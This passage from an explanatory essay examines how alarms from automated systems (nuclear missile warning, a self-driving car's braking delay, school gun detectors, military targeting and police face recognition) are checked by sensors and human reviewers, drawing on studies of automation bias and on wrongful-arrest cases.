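The US system for warning of a nuclear missile attack relies on two different physical signs of a missile, an approach the military calls dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of the burning motor, and ground radars then track the missile. The two methods tend to have different false alarms, since a natural source of heat does not produce a radar track heading for North America.

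US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, report that duty officers at four command posts held a conference when data were ambiguous. From January 1979 to June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four cases went on to the next stage, a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. The last stage, which would include the president, had never taken place.

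The most serious false alarms of those years began outside the sensors. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack sent its data to the live displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the former official Robert Gates's account of what followed. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by phone that 250 missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. A minute before he planned to call the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The military had meanwhile launched ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, also traced the alarm to test data that had entered the operational system.

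On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip corrupted the messages that NORAD sent to the other command posts. The messages normally reported zero missiles, but the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Within minutes, officers concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the reported attack differed from one command post to another. The same thing happened three days later, when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault.

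Two kinds of sensor would not have been enough in either case if all the data had passed through NORAD's computers, because the faults arose after the data had been combined. In June 1980 the other command posts could compare NORAD's messages with data straight from the satellites and from one type of radar. Data from the remaining sensors went only to NORAD, so a fault affecting those would have been harder to spot. Each sensor therefore needs its own route to the gate. If a school's camera and metal detector report through the same server, one software bug could make both report a gun.

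NORAD afterwards installed a display of its outgoing messages and changed their format so that a routine line test no longer looked like an attack report with zeros in it. The bomber force's duty officer previously had instructions to alert crews at any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting them.

People disagree about how safe the system was. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alerts had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the errors. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same errors could have been more dangerous during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. That seems right, since the sensors would have detected a real launch, removing the strongest reason to dismiss the alarm. Four false alarms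 that ended well also cannot show that the chance of a disaster was small.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 US military instruction, which may since have been replaced, that sets different confirmation requirements for different missiles. For attacks on North America, it requires unambiguous warning and relies on both infrared and radar. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, it puts speed first and allows more false reports, because the missiles arrive sooner and the warning is mainly used to let people protect themselves. A false report that makes people take cover does far less harm than one that leads to a nuclear launch.

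### Uber's one-second delay

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. When its software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it withheld the braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took control. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

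The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, with no predicted movement |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
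| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began the one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The software was designed to brake hard after the delay only if it could still avoid the collision, not to make an unavoidable impact less severe. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. The operator had been looking down and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

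The delay mattered less because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with this limit, braking from the start of the delay would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

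Even with the slow build-up, the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking hard about 2.1 seconds before impact. It had first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, which left about 3.5 seconds for checking. The larger failure was that each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement and treated her as a new object. Wald's test instead adds each observation to the earlier ones. The classifications differed, but they all placed an object on the road, and its successive positions would have shown it moving towards the car's lane, which was reason enough to slow down while the system continued to classify her.

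After the crash, Uber removed the delay and programmed the car to brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. This is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph, because Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop and had also changed how the software tracked objects. The NTSB accepted that briefly withholding an action may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but objected that this delay, combined with the decision not to brake for an unavoidable crash, had reduced the layers of safety.

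### When there is time to check

If delay adds a loss of d when the danger is real, checking remains the best choice for an average school alarm as long as d is below about 87. For an alarm with a 10% chance of being a gun, d must be below about 3.4. If each minute of delay adds a loss of 10 when there is a real gunman, the school could check the average alarm for almost nine minutes but the 10% alarm for only 20 seconds.

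The time available also depends on how quickly the harm grows. The delayed setting in the MADIT-RIT trial allowed much less time for the fastest heart rhythms than for slower ones. In a car, the braking distance limits the time for checks. The designer should work out how long it will be before the action would come too late, subtract the time the action takes, and fit the checks into what remains.

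Even the slowest check has to finish before the deadline, so a system cannot rely on an average of two seconds if a check occasionally takes ten. Abdelzaher and colleagues solve this with trigger times. Their system starts with the classifiers that should give the fewest false alarms. If those have not finished by a set time, it switches to a fallback group that is certain to finish before the deadline and still meets the limit on misses.

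A hold, in which the system prepares the action during the check, can save time, but the preparation can itself have effects. After the 1980 alerts, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and raise their own alert in response. An unnamed defence official would not assure them that this wouldn't happen.

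## Confirming with a human reviewer

In many systems, a person checks the alarm before it triggers the action. The formulas for an imperfect check apply to people too, so a reviewer who confirms 95% of real guns and 5% of false alarms is worth as much to the school as a device with the same error rates. But a person's error rates depend heavily on how the organisation sets up the job.

### What a reviewer needs

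Reviewers help most when they have evidence that the classifier lacks. If a reviewer sees only the still image behind an alarm, the shadow or camera angle that misled the classifier may also mislead the reviewer (a common-cause error). With the previous minute of video, a second camera or the phone number of the coach on the field, the reviewer can often find out what the object is.

Reviewers need enough time on each case to use that evidence. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people comparing faces became worse at noticing mismatches under time pressure. They also got worse over a single long session, so reviewers need breaks too.

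An employer should choose reviewers by testing them on the actual task, because a job title does not guarantee skill. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with the people presenting them and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photos. In a separate comparison, the officers were no more accurate than students. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their experience or training.

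The reviewer also needs authority, meaning that a "no" stops the action. A reviewer lacks it if the system acts by default during the review, or if a colleague can trigger the action without learning of the reviewer's decision, as happened at Kenwood High School.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. For a reviewer who sees only alarms, the main risk is confirming a false one.

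Suppose the school's reviewer accepts half of the alarms without really looking and judges the rest independently. The share of false alarms that pass rises from 5% to 52.5%, so armed officers respond to about 52 false alarms in 50 school days instead of 5. The chance that a confirmed alarm is a gun falls from 15% to 1.6%. Even a reviewer who defers on only one alarm in ten nearly triples the number of false responses.

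*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people defer to a robot in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its responses were random.

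| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

Participants would have done better to ignore the robot, but many had a reason to defer to it because they believed it was good at the task. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85. They were wrong to believe this without evidence, since nobody told them which answers had been right. People who review real alarms can also lack this feedback, so they need measured error rates for both the classifier and themselves.

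The robot's agreement was random too, yet participants who kept their answer after it agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence if the reviewer already knew the classifier's answer. A plainer interface would not have helped much. People changed their identification 65.1% of the time when a machine disagreed in a text box and 67.9% of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed.

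The experiments probably exaggerate how often a trained operator would defer. The participants were students and online volunteers, they saw each image for only 0.65 seconds, and the task did not resemble real military procedures. But they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests they took the stakes seriously.

Professionals also defer to automated suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only 46% of the time.

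However, in *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decision-making, participants who received a robot's advice on moral dilemmas often questioned its judgement, and none described following it blindly. But people may be quicker to distrust a machine's moral judgement than its reading of an image. The finding also relies on participants' own explanations, and people can be influenced by advice without mentioning it.

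*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. A reviewer who has worked with a gun detector for a year may have learned to make the same mistakes, and hiding its output would not undo that.

### When the software selects lookalikes

Face recognition matches are especially hard for reviewers to check. The software searches a large database for the most similar faces, so the wrong candidates it returns are often people who look like the person in the photograph.

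White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested human review of face recognition results with real Australian passport photographs. Each participant saw an applicant's photograph above eight candidates the software had chosen from more than a million. The participant had to pick out the applicant's earlier photograph, which was there half the time, or say that it was missing.

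| Group | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who use the software daily | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

A reviewer who always answered "not there" would have scored 50% without ever catching a fraud. Individual passport staff and examiners scored between 20% and 85%, and their years of employment made no difference. The examiners did better mainly because they chose the wrong person less often, though they missed as many true matches as the other groups.

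These figures should not be applied directly to police work today. The software is more than a decade old, participants had only 18 seconds per case, and the two photographs of an adult were taken almost ten years apart on average. The size of the examiners' advantage is also uncertain, because only seven took part. But the main difficulty remains, because a better algorithm searching a larger database will find even closer lookalikes. A police force should measure its reviewers' errors on candidates from its own software, since a test with randomly chosen faces would be much too easy.

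### Missing what is rare

People also tend to miss things they seldom find. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched pictures for a target object. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the school-camera example, 0.89% of alarms are real, so the reviewer sees real alarms about as rarely as participants saw targets in the 1% condition.

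If the school's reviewer also missed 30% of the guns, the total loss over 50 school days would rise from 21.5 to 44. The passport experiment avoided this problem by including a true match in half the lists. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, and they expect real performance to be substantially worse than in their test.

Because real guns are rare, a reviewer who has seen a hundred false alarms may dismiss a real one out of habit. Automation bias can cause the opposite error, where a reviewer confirms nearly everything because the system is new and has a good reputation. The same person could make both errors at different times, so a school needs to measure dismissed guns and confirmed false alarms separately.

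Trust can also depend on when the last mistake happened. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people a classifier's answers for 14 images. Most groups saw one false alarm, minor or severe, at the beginning, the end or a random point. The other groups saw none. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when the error was severe and came last. In the military version of the task, this group's trust was about 0.85 points lower than that of people who saw no error.

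The classifier was equally accurate wherever the mistake fell, so the difference in trust did not reflect a difference in reliability. The evidence for this difference in trust is moderate. There were 16 groups of only about 23 people each, and the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors. The researchers also asked people how much they trusted the classifier but did not test whether people would overrule it. Still, a supervisor should not judge a detector by its last alarm, and should show reviewers its record over several months.

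### When people and machines do better together

A person and a machine together can outperform either alone if they make different mistakes and the person can tell when to overrule the machine. However, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

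Combining AI with human reviewers has worked well in breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas, scored each mammogram for risk, and sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. In results published in 2026, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

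This is compatible with the results from Dratsch and colleagues, who planted wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases to see how radiologists would respond, whereas the Swedish trial measured what happened with the AI's actual errors. A reviewer who defers too much does little damage if the machine is nearly always right. The school's detector is wrong on more than 99% of its alarms, so deference there would be disastrous. Calling a woman back for more tests is also much easier to correct than an armed response.

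### How the cancellation failed at Kenwood

At Kenwood High School on October 20, 2025, the district's reviewers made the right decision, but armed police still came. Taki Allen, the 16-year-old with the Doritos, was waiting outside for a ride home after football practice when Omnilert's detector flagged something in his hand. A company spokesperson told The Banner that Omnilert's monitoring team checked the image, judged that it showed a gun and forwarded it to the district.

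Two district safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator with the county police cancelled the alert by 7:06 p.m., two minutes after it went out, according to Baltimore County Public Schools. When the principal reported it anyway at 7:17, the school's police officer called the local precinct. Officers began arriving at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen said that about eight police cars pulled up and officers pointed guns at him. He told a local station that he wondered whether he was about to die, according to Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. Police handcuffed and searched him and found no weapon. Lawyers from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law helped file the four students' lawsuit on November 17, 2026. According to the group's page *Omnilert*, the suit alleges that the principal sent the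 school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation, which arrived as another text. The principal noticed it only after talking to police who had already cleared the grounds.

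The reviewers cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the police arrived, so they were fast enough. A police department representative was among those who cancelled it, and ten of the 15 people who received the notification were department staff. But the precinct got a separate report by phone, which the cancellation did not stop. The district's superintendent said the program did what it was supposed to do, and Omnilert said the process "functioned as intended". Those statements fairly describe the review up to 7:06, but not a system whose purpose includes keeping armed officers away from false alarms.

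The cause of the false alarm remains unclear. The company blamed the lighting and the way Allen held the bag. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had set off the alert, not the bag of chips itself. If the inspector general is right, warning students not to bring objects that look like weapons would not have prevented the false alarm.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software does not consider race. That reasoning is weak, because face recognition software can make more mistakes with black faces even when race is not an input, as happened with the British police database. Checking for bias would require comparing false alarm rates for different groups of students.

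The image could have been another check. Body-camera footage shows officers studying it after they searched Allen, and several concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. If officers had seen it on the way, with a note that reviewers had cancelled the alert, they might have approached him differently.

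### Making a "no" stop the action

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. The district told WMAR-2 News (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*) that it had adopted the recommendations and retrained all administrators in November 2025. Investigators could not verify the district's claim that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, because the district had no attendance logs.

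Training helps people remember a procedure, but it leaves the same weak point in place. A more reliable fix is for the cancellation to update the alert itself, so that anyone who opened the link or image would see it was no longer active, however they had received it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that cancellations also go automatically into the police dispatch system, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. Designated reviewers would have to agree before anyone could override a cancellation.

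A principal who has seen a gun must still be able to call the police, whatever the reviewers decided. The dispatcher can ask what the caller knows apart from the alert. If the caller has seen or heard something else, that is new evidence, and the dispatcher should send officers. If not, the caller is repeating an alarm that reviewers have already rejected.

Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Banner that the district had had no false positives, but he also described handling alerts about toy weapons, so he may not count those as false positives. Restricting alerts makes a response like the one at Kenwood less likely, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a real alert.

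Even a fairly reliable cancellation process can let through many false responses. In the school-camera example, the reviewer rejects about 95 false alarms in 50 school days. If one in ten of those cancellations failed to stop the police, there would be about 14.5 false armed responses instead of 5. A school should therefore test the cancellation process as often as the detector, in a drill that follows the cancellation through to the dispatcher.

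A human reviewer can also fail to reject a false alarm. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. Officers searched the school and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

### Approving targets in war

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 alleged that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and sources said the main check was whether the person was a man.

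The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a rule can require an independent examination that officers carry out in seconds. If the officers' account is right, the review added very little. An error rate of 10% across 37,000 people means about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Checking a person's sex would catch some of those errors, but it cannot distinguish a militant from a male relative, a police officer or a man with the same name.

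The army could help settle the dispute by publishing how long analysts spent on each target, what evidence they opened and how many targets they rejected. If 10% of the entries were wrong and analysts rejected only 1% of all entries, they must have approved most of the wrong ones. A high rejection rate would be more encouraging, though it would not prove that the analysts had rejected the right people.

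US policy does not require a person to approve every strike. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area and time in which a weapon may select its own targets. The directive also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include some systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

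The directive also requires the operator's controls to be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A design that met these requirements might have helped the Patriot crew who did not expect that the order to ready their launchers would fire a missile. But the directive sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how often operators may wrongly approve a target. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

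### Blind judgements, planted cases and second reviewers

How much the school gains by improving its review depends on which mistake the reviewers make. The table gives the total loss over 50 school days, including the loss of 10 from guns the detector misses.

| Reviewer | False armed responses | Detected guns dismissed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every alarm independently | 5 | 5% | 21.5 |
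| Accepts half the alarms without looking | 52.5 | 2.5% | 66.8 |
| Misses 30% of guns because they are rare | 5 | 30% | 44.0 |
| Two independent reviewers who must both confirm | 0.25 | 9.75% | 21.2 |

In a blind first judgement, the reviewer answers before learning what the classifier concluded. This is meant to prevent deference, but the drone experiments show that it is not enough by itself. All the participants gave their own answer first, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before people see the advice, or showing the advice only on request. A safer rule would let reviewers change their first answer only by citing new evidence, such as footage from another camera.

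Blinding is also difficult when reviewers see only alarms, because they know the detector flagged every clip. The school could mix each alarm with nine ordinary clips and ask what the person in each is holding. At a loss of 0.02 per check, the extra clips would add about 18 to the total loss over 50 school days. If mixing stopped reviewers from deferring to the detector, it would be worthwhile for those who would otherwise accept more than about a fifth of alarms without looking. With one ordinary clip per alarm, the added loss would be only about 2, but reviewers would still know that half the clips were alarms.

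Ordinary clips have the drawback of making guns even rarer in what the reviewer sees, whereas planted test cases make them more common. If the school adds two staged gun alarms to the ten or so false alarms in a normal week, about one alarm in six shows a gun. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into candidate lists to measure errors in the workplace, and they cite research in which feedback made people better at matching faces. Planted cases can give reviewers such feedback immediately.

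They also expose failures that don't appear in routine records. In 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that airport officers using body scanners had failed to detect hidden threat items in 96% of instances at eight airports, according to Defense Daily. Travellers who got through with real weapons would never have reported it. The 96% figure is old and does not separate the officers' errors from the scanners'.

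To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer confirms at least 95% of guns, the school needs 59 planted alarms without a miss, which takes about 30 school weeks at two alarms a week. The staged images must resemble real alarms, and the system must reveal each test as soon as the reviewer has answered, before anyone calls the police. Reviewers who find guns more often may also confirm more false alarms, so the school should keep counting those too.

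A two-person rule protects against one person's mistake. White and colleagues cite research showing that people match faces more accurately when they work in groups, which is some evidence for the rule. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers rejected an image that the company's team had accepted. But as with any two checks that must agree, the rule barely lowers the school's total loss. It is better suited to actions that can wait, such as an arrest based on an old photograph.

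The second reviewer must not know the first one's answer. If the second reviewer copied the first one's answer half the time, the school would have about 2.6 false armed responses in 50 days instead of 0.25. Under the EU's AI Act, users of a remote biometric identification system, such as live face recognition, may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

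The Act exempts police, border and asylum authorities if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest. The rule was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for this category of systems until December 2, 2027 at the latest. An organisation that already uses face recognition can adopt the rule before the deadline if it has enough reviewers for two people to check each match separately.

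## Requiring independent evidence before an arrest

Police need evidence that does not depend on a person's face before they arrest that person over a face recognition result, because a close resemblance can fool two people who separately compare the same two photographs. Many US police departments have a written rule requiring such evidence, but officers have repeatedly arrested people on little more than a search result and a witness who agreed with it.

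### How a face search names someone

An investigative search starts with a probe photo, an image of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera. The software converts the face into a string of numbers called a template and compares it with the template of every photo in a database. It then lists the most similar faces in order.

Live face recognition looks for people the police already want to find, but an investigative search can cover people nobody has ever suspected of anything. Florida's FACES system, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving-licence photos. That figure comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police wrongly arrested.

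A face recognition system that always lists the 20 most similar faces will list 20 innocent people when the culprit is not in the database. A system with a similarity threshold, such as the British police database, can return nobody. Suppose the culprit is in the database in half of all searches and comes first in 80% of those. The top candidate is then the culprit in 40% of all searches, and an innocent person who looks like the culprit in the other 60%.

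### What a "93% match" means

A similarity score measures how close two templates are, so a 93% score does not mean a 93% probability that the photos show the same person. Some systems express the score as a percentage and others as a number up to 1,000.

The probability that a high-scoring candidate is the culprit depends on how often strangers score that high. Suppose again that the culprit is in a database of 38.5 million images in half of searches, and scores at least 93% in 80% of those. If one stranger's photo in a million scores that high, an average search returns about 38 such photos of innocent people, and only about 1% of the candidates who score that high are culprits. If the rate is one in a billion, about 91% are. An officer who knows only the score cannot tell which rate applies.

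Blurred or badly lit probe photos make the score even harder to interpret, because they make strangers harder to tell apart. According to forensic guidance cited by the ACLU, current systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes. A police force could estimate what its scores mean by searching for the culprits in solved cases, using photos of similar quality, and counting how often each score belonged to the right person. These searches would have to include culprits who are not in the database.

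### Why a line-up adds little

After a face recognition search, police often show a witness the candidate's photo among five or so "fillers", photos of people known to be innocent. If the witness picks the candidate, that choice is not independent evidence, because the resemblance that misled the software can also mislead the witness (a common-cause error). The software chose the candidate for looking like the culprit, while the officer chose the fillers for looking like the candidate, so an innocent candidate is likely to resemble the culprit more than any filler does.

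As an invented example, suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time. If police suspected an innocent man for a reason unrelated to his looks, a witness might pick him 5% of the time. A pick would then have a likelihood ratio of 12 and raise the probability of guilt from 40% to 89%. If a search selected the innocent man, witnesses might pick him 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.5, and a pick would raise the probability only from 40% to 50%.

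In a brief for an earlier Detroit case, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. According to Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, tainted line-ups led to at least seven of the known wrongful arrests, which partly supports the argument. But a witness who rejects a lookalike usually prevents the arrest, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often witnesses misidentify a lookalike.

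Better fillers would make the line-up stronger evidence. If all six people looked equally like the culprit, a witness who wrongly picked someone 60% of the time would pick the innocent candidate only 10% of the time, and the likelihood ratio could reach 6. The officer would have to be sure that none of the fillers was the culprit, so they couldn't simply take the next five names on the list. Even then, a line-up would test only whether the candidate looks like the culprit.

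### Evidence that does not depend on the face

An investigator can judge a piece of evidence by asking how likely it would be if the suspect were an innocent lookalike. Suppose automatic cameras record the suspect's car near the crime scene on the evening of the crime. This might happen half the time if the suspect is guilty, but perhaps once in 10,000 cases if the suspect is innocent and lives hundreds of miles away. The likelihood ratio is 5,000, which would raise the probability of guilt from 40% to above 99.9%.

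The absence of a record is much weaker evidence. If the cameras miss half of all visiting cars, finding no record only lowers the probability from 40% to 25%. The suspect may also have travelled in someone else's car. Alibis also vary in strength. A relative's word may be weak evidence, while a workplace entry log or a signed card payment can rule a suspect out.

Physical evidence and features outside the face can also show whether police have the right person. Yu and Wessler report that police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her. Officers could have noticed these differences without any technology.

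### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Dillon's case shows how an investigator can collect independent evidence and still not use it. This account is Dillon's, taken from his lawyers' amended complaint of July 2026. Some of it quotes police records, some rests on his memory, and some is what his lawyers believe but cannot yet prove.

On the night of November 2, 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. In the photos, the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe the face search used these photos rather than the original video.

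A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search in December. According to the notes of the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, the sergeant reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was "a 93% match on facial features". The lawyers believe the sergeant did not mention the other candidates, their scores or the quality of the image.

O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon recalls telling him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January the restaurant's manager picked Dillon's photo out of six and wrote that she was "100%" sure. She had been working that night but had not heard everything the man said to the girl. Police never showed the girl any photos. A search of licence-plate reader records found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county from the day before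 the incident to the day after.

The table compares this evidence with the warrant application, as the ACLU describes both.

| What O'Connell had | What he put in the warrant application |
|---|---|
| A search result from a poor image | "93% match", with nothing about the image |
| A manager who was busy and did not hear everything | She gave "a similar suspect description as the victim" |
| Her statement that the suspect was a regular customer | Nothing |
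| Dillon's address, more than 300 miles away | Nothing |
| No licence-plate hits in three days | Nothing |
| Dillon's denial and description of his scar | Nothing |
| A line-up shown one photo at a time, then all together | A "sequential" line-up |

The most important omission was how far Dillon lived from the restaurant, combined with the manager's remark that the man was a regular. Suppose 1% of the restaurant's regular customers live outside the area, compared with 90% of innocent lookalikes in a statewide database. This evidence alone would lower the probability of guilt from 50%, the figure after the line-up in the earlier example, to about 1%. It also undermines the line-up, because the manager's identification was useful only if she had seen the man several times, and a regular was very unlikely to be Dillon.

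The missing licence-plate hits were weaker evidence, for the reasons given above. A denial is weak too, since guilty people also deny crimes. But O'Connell could have checked the scar against the footage. The restaurant may also have had payment records from the suspect's order, and older footage of a regular customer.

O'Connell had plenty of time for these checks before requesting the warrant on July 31, 2024. That was seven and a half months after the search, and the file has no entries for the last six of those months. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on August 26. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped all charges on October 24, but Dillon says people still ask him about the accusation, and he now avoids talking to children in public.

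No one disputes that prosecutors dropped the case. Dillon alleges that O'Connell left out the evidence deliberately or recklessly, and that the sergeant's description of the score was at least reckless. Hoodline (2026) reported that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to comment, and News From The States reported that the city of Jacksonville Beach does not comment on pending litigation. The city's police had earlier said that they send every warrant request to the State Attorney's Office, which alone decides whether to proceed.

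Two sheriffs' offices have publicly rejected arresting someone on the basis of a face recognition result. T.K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff and a defendant in Dillon's lawsuit, said he would probably kick out of his office anyone who brought him a face recognition hit as the basis for an arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to rely solely on Dillon's appearance in the results. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) originally named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the amended version does not.

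The word "solely" in that criticism is a problem because O'Connell also had the line-up. An officer can sincerely believe that a witness has independently confirmed a match when the witness has only repeated it.

### Arrests at a distance

Several other cases also involve suspects who lived far from the crime. In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained. Yu and Wessler say police appear not to have investigated whether she could have been at the scene at the time. The marshals were carrying out another agency's warrant, as was the deputy who arrested Dillon and told him, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville."

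In England, Thames Valley Police asked Hampshire Police to arrest Alvi Choudhury over a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles from his home in Southampton. His solicitor, Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the photo that matched was over four years old and was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Choudhury spent almost ten hours in custody. Gould says the officers who came to interview Choudhury quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture. If so, a visit to his home before the arrest would have cleared him.

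Each person who passes on an identification can leave out information that the next person needs. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. Yu and Wessler report that a bank investigator had sent a picture to an email list, where someone ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition software, but police in two other counties learned only that the suspect had been "recognized".

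### How many such arrests there have been

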